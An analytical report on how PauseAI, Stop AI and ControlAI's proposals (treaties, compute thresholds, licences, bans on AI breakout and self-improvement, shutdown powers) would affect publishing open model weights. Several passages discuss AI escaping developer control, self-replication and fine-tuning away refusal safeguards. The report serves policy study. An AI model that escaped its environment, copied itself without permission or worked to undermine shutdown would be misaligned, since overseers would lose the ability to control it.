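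His prediction about lost credibility is harder to assess, and nobody in the thread had evidence for it beyond intuition. Johnston had at least some experience, and he may well be right that passers-by don't study the wording of slogans. But his rule doesn't clearly excuse this protest, because he listed corporate outreach among the settings where precision matters. The protesters were asking one company to change one policy, and they chose a time when they could talk to its staff.

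Barnett had already put it more accurately. He granted that the Llama models weren't dangerous yet, but wrote that it was worth rejecting the idea that a developer can make a model safe just by making the original weights safe. His version is true and supports the campaigners' demand. They could have used it in an announcement, though it would have been hard to fit on a banner.

### From proliferation to extinction

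The 2023 press release covers fraud, hacking and chemical and biological attacks, and does not mention human extinction. Later campaign texts are mostly about extinction and superintelligence, and rarely mention weights.

Elmore had doubts while she prepared the protest. On LessWrong she called it "kind of an experiment" and planned to focus her next several events on a pause, which people could support for any reason. Another commenter there had warned her that giving models away looks virtuous to most people, so a protest against it might make closed developers such as OpenAI look better by comparison.

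PauseAI had been warning about extinction all along. According to its FAQ, which dates its first protest announcement to May 2023, the group aims to reduce the risks of AI, "including the risk of human extinction". The proliferation message was therefore more a brief departure by one organiser than a starting point for the whole movement.

By September 2025, PauseAI was stating that theme more strongly. In a newsletter announcing funding from the Future of Life Institute, it wrote of a "race to superintelligence" and promoted events for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It also removed the word "temporary" from its public call for a pause, because some people had taken the word to mean that the safety problem would be solved quickly. The group said its position had not changed. The newsletter's news items included OpenAI's release of GPT-5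 but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI published that same week.

The coalition that Johnston wanted has also formed. Transformer reported that at the London march in February 2026, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including labour, art and democracy, and had all concluded "slow down". The following month, PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

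ControlAI has followed orthonormal's advice more closely and makes the extinction argument directly. In August 2026, the headline on its *Superintelligent AI* page was that top experts say AI poses "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". ControlAI applies the nuclear comparison to superintelligence itself, whereas in 2023 it was applied to downloadable files.

This framing avoids the mistake Ngo complained about, because it is plainly about future systems, but it has accuracy problems of its own. In May 2023 many prominent researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. If ControlAI's headline rests on that statement, it turns a claim about priorities into a claim about the size of the risk.

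Experts also disagree widely about the size of the risk. The PauseAI FAQ reports estimates from AI safety researchers that range from 2% to 97%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%, and it rightly warns that both groups may be biased samples. It then asks readers whether they would board an aircraft whose engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. Most people would also refuse to board at the median estimate of 5%, so the FAQ could have used that lower figure without weakening its argument.

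The extinction argument also gives campaigners less reason to care about weight release. In August 2026 Alexander wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its activism. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open-weight AI, but they treated this as collateral damage.

In November, danielms (2026) argued in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that people who want to stop frontier development don't need to ban open weights. In this account, the danger is an AI that keeps improving itself until nobody can contain it. Current open models aren't capable enough to start that process, and the smaller laboratories that might use them lack the computing power. The companies' unreleased models are much further along. danielms discloses in the first line that they work for a company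 that serves open-weight models.

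## What do PauseAI and StopAI demand, and where do open-weight models fit?

PauseAI wants governments to decide which models companies may train and deploy. Its 2024 and 2025 proposals do not mention weight release, although several clauses would restrict it, some severely. Stop AI mentions weight release only in a single line in a list of secondary demands. The demands at the London and San Francisco marches of early 2026 did not mention it.

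### Limits on training

The 9 October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal calls for a treaty signed by every member state of the United Nations. The treaty would create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval for new training runs above a certain size, and PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. Parameters are essentially the model's weights. One billion is a low threshold, since the smallest version of Llama 2 had seven billion and a model with one billion can run on a phone.

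A second and much higher limit marks the point at which training would have to stop unless somebody could guarantee the system's safety. A general AI system would cross it by meeting any one of three conditions:

- It has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. These are floating-point operations, the individual sums and multiplications that a computer carries out.
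- Its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

The compute figure is a common one in these campaigns, and ControlAI would also start requiring a training licence at 10^25 FLOP.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* explains why the group added the third condition, a cap on capabilities. Better training data, better algorithms and cleverer ways of running a model can all make a small model dangerous, so limits on size and compute would miss some dangerous models. PauseAI admits that the cap is tricky to enforce because a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training. The group also chose not to define "general" and "narrow" AI. It expects the three conditions to separate them, since narrow systems such as image classifiers for medical diagnosis tend to be small.

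None of these clauses mentions weight release, but the upper limit would prevent it for the models it covers by stopping anyone from training them. The effect below that limit is harder to predict because PauseAI doesn't say on what grounds the agency could refuse a training run for a model with between one billion and one trillion parameters. Depending on its view of open weights, the agency could reject every developer who planned to publish them or approve them all.

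Fine-tuning is another gap. Read literally, the clause covers someone who downloads a seven-billion-parameter model and trains it further at home, because that person is training a model above the agency's threshold. PauseAI probably wasn't thinking of hobbyists, but the clause doesn't exempt them.

### Permission to deploy

Deployments would also need the agency's approval, after tests that include red-teaming. PauseAI would allow a model to be deployed only after independent testers had established that it had no dangerous capabilities.

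The proposal doesn't define deployment, but PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* describes it as the stage "where the trained model is shared with the public", which includes putting weights on the internet. The clause therefore restricts weight release by implication. The Meta protest left open what kind of model would be safe enough to publish, and the clause gives part of PauseAI's answer, which is a model without dangerous capabilities.

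PauseAI sets the same test for a model behind an API and for one that anybody can download, although a mistake about the second is much harder to correct. It warns that the list of dangerous capabilities may change as AI improves, and that model evaluations are not enough on their own. If a model passes its tests in January and the agency adds a new capability to the list in June, a company that hosts the model can take it offline and submit it again, but a company that has published the weights can do nothing about the copies. An agency that took both warnings seriously would have to demand a wider margin of safety for downloads, and it might never approve a very capable model for release in that form. The proposal leaves these decisions to the agency.

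### Liability and limits on publication

PauseAI lists two further measures partly because they would slow AI down. One is a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, which would affect both open and closed developers. The other would hold the creators of AI models liable for criminal acts that people commit with their systems.

The liability clause resembles the Meta protesters' call for the company to take responsibility for harms, but it is more specific because it covers crimes and specifies who would be liable. Both demands would burden companies that publish weights most, and would give them a reason to stop publishing them. PauseAI makes no exception for models that other people have altered, so a developer could remain liable for as long as copies of its model existed, including copies fine-tuned for crime. PauseAI says the clause is meant to give developers more reason to make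 their models safe.

The only publishing limits in the proposal apply to research. PauseAI expects training costs to keep falling until someone can train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. Tracking large chip purchases would then no longer work. To prepare for this, the group suggests limiting the publication of new training algorithms, citing the transformer, the design behind virtually all recent language models, as an example of how much a single published idea can change. It also suggests limiting advances in computer hardware.

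It seems odd to restrict the publication of training methods without mentioning the weights themselves. Presumably PauseAI thought that if its limits on training worked, there would be no dangerous model to publish. But the clause does affect weights that are already public, because it would also limit the publication of "runtime improvements", meaning better ways of running a finished model. PauseAI included these because some could drastically change what existing models can do. The owner of a closed model can decide not to use a published improvement, but nobody can make that decision for everyone who has downloaded an open model. Limiting publication would be one of the few ways left to keep those copies from becoming more capable.

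This is also among the hardest of PauseAI's ideas to defend. The 2024 version says governments could ban such algorithms in ways similar to how they ban illegal pornographic media. Readers who would support a pause on giant training runs may object to treating a computer science paper that way. PauseAI concedes in its discussion of the risks of a pause that software is harder to trace than hardware, so these limits would be harder to enforce than limits on compute.

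### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In the version dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI stopped using GPT-4 as the standard for its third condition and instead set an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the threshold hardly changed, but a fixed score is easier to check than a comparison with a product that its developer keeps updating. The condition is also stricter than it looks, because developers learn to reach any given score with smaller and cheaper models. Each year it would cover models that are easier to train and to run at home.

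The bigger change was in how PauseAI wanted a treaty to be made. Three AI safety summits had produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI worried that ordinary treaty-making would take years. It now asked for a faster process that would involve the United States and China and that no single country could veto. The clauses on deployment, liability and publication did not change.

The version of 5 April 2026 names the international agency the AI Safety Agency. PauseAI also dropped the comparison to pornography and now points out that other fields, such as biosecurity, have limited the publication of dangerous research quite effectively. This comparison is much better because biologists also have to weigh the value of open science against what a stranger might do with a published method.

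One of the new clauses, which is important for open weights, would let a large enough coalition of opposing countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe. The coalition could also object to details, including the instructions the system receives and "the values instilled in it".

This veto only makes sense for a system that somebody still controls. A company that runs a model on its own servers can agree to instructions, and inspectors can check that it keeps to them. But anyone who downloads a model can write their own instructions and change its values by fine-tuning. Countries that had negotiated over those values would have no reason to accept a release that let any user undo the agreement. The 2026 clause therefore comes close to banning weight release for superhuman systems, even those that everyone agrees are safe.

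### PauseAI's explicit sentence

PauseAI states its position on weight release on its page about the four levels of regulation, which gives this example of a rule: "Disallow deployment and open-sourcing of models with dangerous capabilities." This rule is narrower than the demand made outside Meta, which had no exceptions, because it would still let developers publish models without such capabilities.

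The rest of the page helps to explain why PauseAI doesn't campaign on this sentence. The group divides the life of a model into stages and argues that the later governments step in, the higher the risk:

1. Rules on usage, such as a ban on dangerous instructions, depend on the good behaviour of potentially millions of users.
2. Rules on deployment, including the one on open-sourcing, depend on a much smaller number of developers.
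3. Rules on training prevent dangerous models from existing at all, as long as developers comply.
4. Rules on hardware and algorithms make such models hard to train even for developers who don't comply.

PauseAI thinks the first two levels offer little protection against existential risk. A ban on publishing dangerous weights still allows a company to create them, and PauseAI notes that the model could then leak or escape its developers' control. The 2023 LLaMA leak shows that the worry about leaks is realistic, because Meta had limited access to the model, the sort of precaution a deployment rule might require.

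The same framework contains a good argument against weight release, though PauseAI doesn't spell it out. Once a developer has published a model's weights, rules on deployment can no longer control the copies. That leaves governments mostly with rules on usage, which PauseAI considers the weakest kind. The group suggests that a ceiling on training could also cover fine-tuning, but for a downloaded model that also depends on users obeying the rule.

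Elsewhere, PauseAI says little about open-weight models. Its discussion of how a pause might go wrong covers China, secret development and cheaper hardware, but not open weights. In early 2026 its website's index listed pages on the environmental impact of AI, cybersecurity and Google DeepMind's broken promises, but none on open-weight models.

The group's FAQ doesn't discuss open-weight models either, though one of its answers affects them. PauseAI says that almost all existing AI and most future models would remain legal under its proposal, so a person who has already downloaded Llama 2 could presumably keep it. That answer was easier to give when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. Developers have since published the weights of stronger models. PauseAI would forbid companies to train such models, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version addresses what should happen to those already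 released.

This omission weakens PauseAI's reply to critics who fear that a pause would drive AI development underground. PauseAI answers that the chips and power stations needed for a large training run are hard to hide, and that non-state groups probably couldn't gather the resources to train a human-level system in secret until at least a decade after the big companies could. That estimate seems to assume that such a group would start from nothing. A group that started from strong published weights would skip much of the most expensive work. It's unclear how much this would shorten the decade, but PauseAI ought to address the question because its proposal depends on the delay.

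### What Stop AI wants destroyed

Stop AI wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy existing ones, and permanently ban their development. It currently counts a model as general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4. As a first step, it wants every neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP destroyed immediately. PauseAI wants to bar companies from training future models above the same threshold.

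Stop AI then proposes lowering the limit by a factor of ten trillion, to 10^12 FLOP, as a precaution against more efficient algorithms. The group compares this level to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 with 80 teraFLOPS. But that figure is Watson's speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while the proposed limit applies to the total operations used to train a model. Watson would have reached the limit in about an eightieth of a second.

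The limit would allow very little training. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text that the model reads. A tiny model with one million parameters could therefore read only about 170,000 fragments, roughly the length of a long novel, before it reached 10^12 operations. Stop AI says the limit would permit some innovation in specialised tools, but in practice it would rule out nearly every useful neural network, including the medical image classifiers that PauseAI takes care to protect. Stop AI acknowledges that phasing out these systems quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, and says this would be better than human extinction. The group may have confused the two units and meant something less drastic, but its willingness to accept such a collapse suggests otherwise.

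Stop AI explicitly demands a ban on "open-source proliferation" much later in the document, among the "current harms" it wants governments to ban. The demand is one line, between a ban on AI in mass surveillance and a ban on AI in fields where biased training data does more harm than good. Stop AI doesn't say which models count as "large", and it supports the demand only with the reference to the Meta protest. The demand would matter only if governments granted it without Stop AI's main demand, under which nobody would be allowed to have a large model to publish.

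In the same list, Stop AI also wants to ban the creation and use of all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to destroy any that already exists. This would affect users of open-weight models far more than the previous item. A person with a small language model on a laptop might be allowed to keep the file but could not lawfully generate text with it.

Stop AI would also create a US federal agency to protect Americans from AI, and would require the agency's staff to believe that controlling a superhuman AI is impossible. It has designed the agency so that no test result could persuade the staff to approve a powerful model, whereas PauseAI's agency could in principle approve one after testing it.

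### Copies that people have already downloaded

Stop AI doesn't explain how governments would destroy an open-weight model. Its enforcement proposals target companies. It would disband those that build general-purpose AI, track computer hardware the way governments track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off any company that broke the ban.

Governments could remove some released models from circulation with existing methods. They could make hosting sites take down the files, which would stop most casual downloads. They could also make possession a crime, as they do for some kinds of illegal images, and law-abiding users would probably delete their copies. Hardware tracking would help with the largest models, which need expensive machines to run. None of these measures would find copies stored offline, so determined users would probably keep theirs. Finding those copies would require searches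 of private computers on a scale that is hard to reconcile with the group's wish to protect democracy from AI.

Stop AI reasons that the companies leading the AI race are all in the United States, so campaigners should stop them first and then help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their own governments. That order may suit a campaign against OpenAI, but it suits one against weight release much less well, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI publish their weights from China, and Americans can download them.

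### Barricades

Stop AI's strategy is to bring 3.5% of the population into active protest, which in the United States would mean about 12 million people. The number comes from research associated with the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on how often peaceful movements succeed in overthrowing tyrannical governments. Stop AI applies it to the US government, which it calls tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. It also credits road blockades by the British group Just Stop Oil with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain, and points out that far less than 1% of the population took part.

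The proposal claims that a small group could "very easily stop" the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser was more modest, describing a small blockade as a way to be a nuisance to the company and draw public attention. The organiser thought that stopping development would take many communities acting together.

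Police have arrested several members for blocking OpenAI's doors, and one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, served the two-week sentence in 2026. The group promises in its proposal never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. That promise came into doubt when co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared after the alleged assault of November 2025. According to the Wikipedia article *Stop AI*, OpenAI and the local police feared violence and locked down the company's San Francisco offices.

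Stop AI has concentrated on OpenAI. One reason may be that barricades make some sense against a company that keeps its models on its own premises, with staff and machines in known places, but are useless against copies that people have already downloaded. When Stop AI announced another protest at OpenAI in July 2025, it demanded a permanent ban on human-level AI and the shutdown of the company, and didn't mention weights. It supported these demands with a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. The institute also reported on its page about that poll that voters opposed open-sourcing AI models, but Stop AI didn't use that finding.

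### The marches in London and San Francisco

The London march of 28 February 2026 brought together people with different complaints about AI. PauseAI UK organised it with several other groups, chiefly Pull the Plug, a group founded by Harry Atkinson in late 2025 that campaigns on the harms AI already causes. PauseAI's press release put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. PauseAI UK's later review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives a figure of around 300. Both figures come from the organisers, but Transformer agreed that it was the biggest AI protest yet in the UK.

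The marchers started at OpenAI and passed the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google around King's Cross. They finished with an assembly, where small groups discussed their fears about AI. The central demand, set out on PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, was that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support a pause "in principle". This meant saying that they would pause if every other developer did so at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries complied.

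This demand is much easier to meet than the one made outside Meta in 2023. Meta would have had to change its policy on its own, while its competitors carried on. In London, the organisers asked companies only to say what they would do if everyone else agreed, which a chief executive could do without making any immediate changes. This was partly deliberate, because the organisers saw such statements as a first step towards binding international rules. The coalition asked more of the British government. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), it wanted ministers to support a global pause on frontier research, and to set up citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

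None of these demands concerned weight release, even though the march passed Meta. A company could have made the statement the marchers wanted and still released the weights of its best existing model.

Three weeks later, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race held a similar march in San Francisco. Stop The AI Race (2026) asked the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to a conditional global pause. The group said Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already taken the first step, and that it was now the turn of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The march therefore went from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI, Musk's company.

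Futurism reported that Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. That may be true, but the previous record was low. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, a report for the local ABC station, put the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens". The marchers included Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder who had left the group the previous summer. He had earlier spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic.

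Trazzi told reporters that the danger lay in AI that can automate AI research and improve itself, which could lead to human extinction. That argument concerns what the leading companies build in-house, whether or not they release it. Two of the three companies had already published weights, OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b and xAI with Grok-1 in 2024, but the organisers' demand did not concern those releases. The march began at 500 Howard Street, on the street where Elmore's group had stood outside Meta in 2023. Meta was not on the route, although the organisers had promised to visit every major AI laboratory in the city.

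## What does ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" prohibit, and what would that mean for weight release?

"A Narrow Path" would prohibit superintelligence, along with kinds of AI that ControlAI thinks could lead to it or escape human control. It would also require developers of large models to have a licence. ControlAI doesn't mention publishing weights in its summary of the plan or in its American brief for legislators, which proposes similar measures. Publishing a weak model would probably remain legal. But several of the rules depend on developers still controlling their models after finishing them, so a developer who had published a powerful model could not comply.

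### Twenty years without superintelligence

In October 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers based on the assumption that AI could cause human extinction. The plan is meant to solve that problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, through measures agreed between countries rather than imposed by one. ControlAI said it had found no other plan that tried to do this comprehensively.

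The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions to keep these measures in place despite rivalry between countries and attempts by governments or private groups to build dangerous AI. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, with the aim of eventually building transformative AI under human control. The London Futurists podcast called this "no anti-AI campaign" in the introduction to its episode *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*.

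Phase 0 matters most for weight release. It combines the prohibitions with a licensing regime and a treaty, and it would last 20 years, which creates a problem that a short pause wouldn't have. Weights published in the first year would still be in circulation in the twentieth, when people would have better hardware and probably better ways to fine-tune them. One commenter on LessWrong thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres wouldn't easily stop people from improving algorithms. If that is right, a model that was harmless when published might not stay harmless for 20 years.

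Phase 1 gives ControlAI another reason to worry about weight release, because the published weights of a powerful model would give a head start to a private group secretly building superintelligence. ControlAI's summary states neither conclusion, but both follow from the plan's aims.

### What the prohibitions cover

ControlAI lists four prohibitions in its undated briefs for legislators. The American version of its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator outside the Department of Commerce. Commissioners from both parties would lead it, and fees from regulated companies could fund it. ControlAI also wrote a version for any country, which defines the prohibitions more clearly.

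The prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence, so a developer couldn't avoid them by publishing a small model. Under the version for any country, the regulator could take away an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally.

The ban on superintelligence requires that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". ControlAI gives no test for this. A model can beat most people at some tasks and fail badly at others, and the brief doesn't specify at how many tasks it would have to beat them. On its website, ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, which is a much higher threshold. A model that was slightly better than people at most office work would break the rule in the brief but be far less powerful than a nation. The definition a legislature chose would determine whether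 a company could train such a model and then perhaps publish its weights.

In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) looks for weaknesses in six of the policies in ControlAI's plan. The critique begins by correcting vague definitions, and finds that the policies on which capabilities AI systems may have are not technically sound.

The ban on "unbounded" AI would probably restrict weight release the most. An AI is unbounded if it has no safety case, which ControlAI describes as a robust argument for why the AI won't use certain capabilities of concern. Nobody would be allowed to develop or deploy such a system. (A stray negative in the American brief reverses the meaning of this rule, presumably by accident.)

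A company that keeps its model on its own servers can base this argument on the model's refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and staff who watch for abuse. None of these safeguards would still work once the weights were published. A company that planned to publish would have to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities and that nobody could readily add them by fine-tuning. It could reasonably argue this for a weak model, but this may be impossible for a very capable one.

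Some developers still hope to make a safety case for releasing weights. Thinking Machines supports publishing safe models, though its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concedes that release is irreversible. The company is researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. If they can, someone might produce a model that is good at most things but useless for making a virus, and write a safety case for publishing it.

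Thinking Machines also proposes releasing models in stages and supporting defenders, so that the outside world is better prepared. These measures might reduce the harm from a release, but they would do little for a safety case under ControlAI's definition, which covers what the AI will do rather than how well everyone else could cope.

Under the ban on "environmental breakout", an AI system must not be able to escape its designated environment. It also must not access outside systems or networks if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe by design. The access rule applies "even with authorisation", so an owner's permission would be no defence.

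This rule makes sense for a model on a company's servers, where the company designates the environment and decides what to connect to it. People who download a model make these decisions themselves and can give it access to a web browser or an email account. ControlAI doesn't specify whether the original developer would be responsible for that access. If so, publishing almost any model that can use such tools would be legally risky. Otherwise, the rule would restrict downloaded models only as far as the people running them obeyed it.

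ControlAI also says the regulator should prohibit the capability of "unauthorised replication", but doesn't define the term. It more likely refers to an AI copying itself without permission than to people copying weights, because it appears next to breakout and self-improvement.

### The objection to "No AIs improving AIs"

The remaining prohibition would stop people from using AI to build or upgrade other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". In the American brief, ControlAI says the rule is meant to prevent runaway development that people can no longer control.

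A commenter on LessWrong argued that the rule wasn't worth including in *A Narrow Path* because it addressed few dangers that the other measures didn't already cover, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The commenter preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other three prohibitions and relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

ControlAI replied that "A Narrow Path" narrows the rule by applying it only to "found systems", which are AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, as opposed to AI or any other code that people write themselves. ControlAI said that found systems are involved in a very small subset of all AI activities and that the rule would leave most innocuous software alone.

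The commenter then asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, since developers find their models' weights by optimisation. If so, the commenter thought the rule was still fairly onerous. The authors don't seem to have answered.

The commenter was right about the definition, since a language model's weights are a textbook example of something a developer finds by optimisation. The rule would ban using one found system to improve another, but it would not ban every found system. ChatGPT could still answer questions about cooking, but its users couldn't ask it to help write the training code for a new model. That is a common use, so the ban would be disruptive. "A Narrow Path" is probably right that most software would escape the ban, but this matters less because the ban would cover the kind of software that people now care about.

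The rule would be especially hard to enforce for open-weight models. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. A company that sells access through an API can forbid this and close the accounts of customers who seem to be doing it. If the company publishes the weights instead, it can still ban distillation in the licence, but it has no accounts to close and won't know who is breaking the ban, so a regulator would have to find the offenders itself.

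### Applying for the licences

In the American brief, ControlAI proposes separate licences for training models, operating large computing facilities and building applications, but none for publishing model weights. The obstacles are easier to see by following a hypothetical developer that wants to train a large model and put its weights online.

"A Narrow Path" would require a developer to get a training licence if it planned to use more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk when it develops and deploys the model for its intended use, including procedures for shutting down AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. A developer that used 10^25 FLOP or less would not need a training licence, and could publish the resulting model as long as it respected the prohibitions.

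The shutdown procedure is the first difficulty, because the developer could honestly promise to stop its own service but not private copies of the model. For a fairly weak model, the developer might still persuade the regulator that the risk could never become unacceptable. That is the most plausible way to get a training licence for an open-weight model.

The developer might also get its licence based on a plan for a hosted service and later decide to publish the weights. ControlAI doesn't specify whether that change would need fresh approval. But it wants licensing to keep models from endangering the public "before, during, and after development" and wants the regulator to monitor deployment, so the regulator would be unlikely to treat publication as a minor change.

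The compute licence applies to cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, a speed at which reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about three years. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The imaginary developer could rent machines from a licensed provider, so it might not need its own compute licence.

This licence would not stop publication. It would give the regulator some information afterwards, because anyone fine-tuning the published model on a large scale would probably have to rent machines from a provider that knew who they were. Someone running the model on a home computer would be far below the limit.

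The application licence is for developers who build products on a licensed model. They would have to declare their intended purposes and sectors, and might need further approval from those sectors' regulators. ControlAI says in a footnote that some congressional leaders want to regulate AI sector by sector. It fears that an unscrupulous company could then develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use.

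A developer that publishes weights has no single use to declare. People might use the model to summarise medical records, write advertisements or do things the developer never thought of. The brief also leaves open whether publishing weights counts as an application. If it doesn't, the developer might not need this licence, and the obligation would pass to everyone who built something with the download.

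If the obligation did pass to users, they would lose one of the main attractions of open-weight models, the freedom to adapt them without asking permission. A hospital would have to apply before using a licensed model to sort its records, but a fraudster would ignore the requirement. For downloaded models, the application licence would therefore be a rule on usage, which PauseAI considers the weakest kind of regulation.

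Smaller developers might also find the process harder than large ones. Giftson T criticised the plan's licensing framework as inequitable. Funding the regulator through fees could make this worse, since a university or non-profit that gives its model away has no sales revenue to cover them.

### Changing a model after approval

ControlAI intends the application licence to keep approved models within the safety rules when someone modifies them, particularly in ways that make them more capable. The regulator would automatically approve applications that are substantially similar to ones it has already licensed and involve no significant increase in capability.

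The regulator could enforce this fairly easily for a hosted model. The company knows when it updates the model and which customers have fine-tuned a version through its API. If a version worried the regulator, the company could withdraw it.

Once a model's weights are published, people its developer doesn't know can modify it, and some of them try to disable its safeguards. The regulator could require each of these people to apply for approval, but it wouldn't know who they were. It could instead hold the original developer responsible for whatever they did, but then few developers would risk publishing weights. ControlAI proposes neither, and its requirement for approving modifications doesn't seem to have been written for models that anyone can download.

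Another weakness of the automatic approval is that it depends on whether an application makes the model more capable, while the most worrying modification of an open-weight model often adds no capability. Training a model to stop refusing requests only exposes what it could already do. On a literal reading of the rule, the modified model might qualify for automatic approval, although it could be much more dangerous than the original. The regulator could still object that it broke other safety rules. ControlAI would do better to make any loss of safeguards a reason for review.

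### Ordering a shutdown

A board of experts within the American regulator would set the thresholds for licences and could order the shutdown of dangerous AI models or applications. ControlAI's British brief proposes a similar board with the same power to order shutdowns.

An order to shut down an application could work even if the application used published weights. If the makers of Dean.Bot had built it on Llama 2, for example, a regulator could still have ordered them to turn it off, because they were identifiable people running a public chatbot.

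An order to shut down the model would mostly fail. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Licensed data centres could still stop running it, which would matter most for the largest models. Khawam similarly argues that export controls on open-weight models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

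In the comments on *A Narrow Path*, one reader understood that the company developing a model or the provider running it would have to shut it down in an emergency. The reader worried that they would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and proposed giving the off switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly. The reader then decided that the plan already moved toward this through controls built into the chips, and that it relied on companies only until those controls were widespread.

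Chip controls might be the only part of the plan that could shut down a downloaded model on a private machine, but they would work only on chips that have them, and people already own a great many that don't. Until the controls are common, a regulator that wants to be able to shut a model down has to decide whether to allow its release before anyone publishes the weights. If the model might turn out to be dangerous, the safest decision would nearly always be to refuse. ControlAI doesn't write that its regulator should refuse, but a regulator that took its shutdown power seriously would have a strong reason to.

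The American regulator could also block weight release through its security standards, which ControlAI wants to cover cybersecurity, physical security and protection against insider threats. Presumably one purpose is to stop spies or disgruntled employees from stealing a powerful model. Publishing the weights would defeat that purpose, so a company probably could not release a model that needed such protection.

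### A licence that ControlAI left out

Other licensing proposals deal with publication directly. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a regime in which the government would track and license the hardware for frontier AI, track and license its creation, and license its dissemination. LawAI calls the last part "AI Proliferation". ControlAI's compute and training licences correspond roughly to hardware and creation, but it has a licence for applications in place of one for dissemination.

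According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which came before ControlAI's plan, also required companies developing certain powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights. A legislator who wanted to regulate the publication of weights therefore had examples to copy, but ControlAI's brief does not provide one.

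The omission could matter in an American court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how the constitution would limit laws against dangerous AI. They think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they conclude that restricting the open release of models would be an administrative prior restraint, meaning that officials would be blocking publication in advance. American courts are usually very suspicious of such restraints.

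A regulator that refused to let a company publish its weights should therefore expect a lawsuit. Its lawyers would have a stronger case if Congress had clearly given it that power and explained why it was needed. Under ControlAI's brief, they would have to argue that the rules on safety cases, modifications and shutdowns imply the power. The argument might succeed, since those rules make little sense for a powerful model that anyone can download. But a legislator who wants the regulator to be able to block weight releases would be unwise to leave that power implied, and one who doesn't should ask ControlAI to add an exemption.

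### ControlAI's public argument

ControlAI has campaigned more on what companies build than on how they distribute it. When *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* came out, the group's website listed campaigns to control deepfakes, scaling and foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses). A campaign on foundation models could cover both open and closed models.

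ControlAI, which warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, now demands a worldwide ban on it that would apply to open and closed developers alike. Its recent writing has continued to focus on the leading closed developers. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a ControlAI blog post written with Miotti, cites a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk rating in its safety framework, in one of its models.

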